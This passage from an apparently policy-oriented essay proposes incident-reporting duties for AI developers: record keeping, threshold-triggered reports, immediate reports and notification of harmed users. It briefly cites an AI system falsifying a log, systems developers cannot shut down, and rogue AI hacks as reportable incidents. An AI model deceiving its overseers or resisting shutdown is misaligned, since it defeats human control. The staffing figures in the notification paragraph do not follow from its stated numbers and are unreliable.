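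Totals are also easy to manipulate, because a company can leave a case out by grading it "low". Auditors would therefore need the underlying records. The European Commission's Code requires developers to keep documents about serious incidents for at least five years. A regulator could extend that rule to moderate harm, with strict limits on who may read the documents.

A quarter is a long time to wait if a faulty update is hurting people, so the regulator could also require a report whenever harm rises above a tolerance. Gomez and colleagues suggest three triggers: a sudden jump above the baseline, a sustained rise over a set period, and a breach of a fixed limit for one type of harm. They warn that reliable baselines will need sustained data collection, probably pooled across developers. A company with hundreds of millions of users might have a usable baseline fairly soon, but a newcomer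 would have little data to compare its figures with.

Immediate reports would cover dangers such as stolen weights, expert-level help with weapons, and a system that the developer can't shut down. They could also cover deception like the falsified log, without SB 53's condition about catastrophic risk. The argument for making these reports compulsory is that developers are often the only people who can see the danger and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report it. The first report could be short, since SB 53 already lets developers amend a report when they learn more.

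The list of reportable incidents is hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that loss of control and even weapons capability lack agreed methods of evaluation. It compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. Theft of model weights is the easiest item to define, so a regulator could start there and add others as tests improve. SB 53 won't prompt that by itself, because the annual review it requires covers the definition of a frontier developer but not the definition of an incident.

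Some supporters of narrow laws, including the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, have already moved towards such a list. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California was wrong to settle for the narrower law.

Notifying the people harmed would cost the company the most. If each case took five hours of calls, letters and enquiries, 5,600 cases a week would need more than 900 full-time staff. If the company learned of only one in 20 of those cases, it would need about 47. That difference gives companies a strong financial reason not to look for harm.

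With all four duties in place, the user frightened for five weeks would get a call, a letter and an apology, and the regulator would see one more case in a quarterly total. The user with ten days of distress would still get nothing unless the company chose to respond to a complaint.
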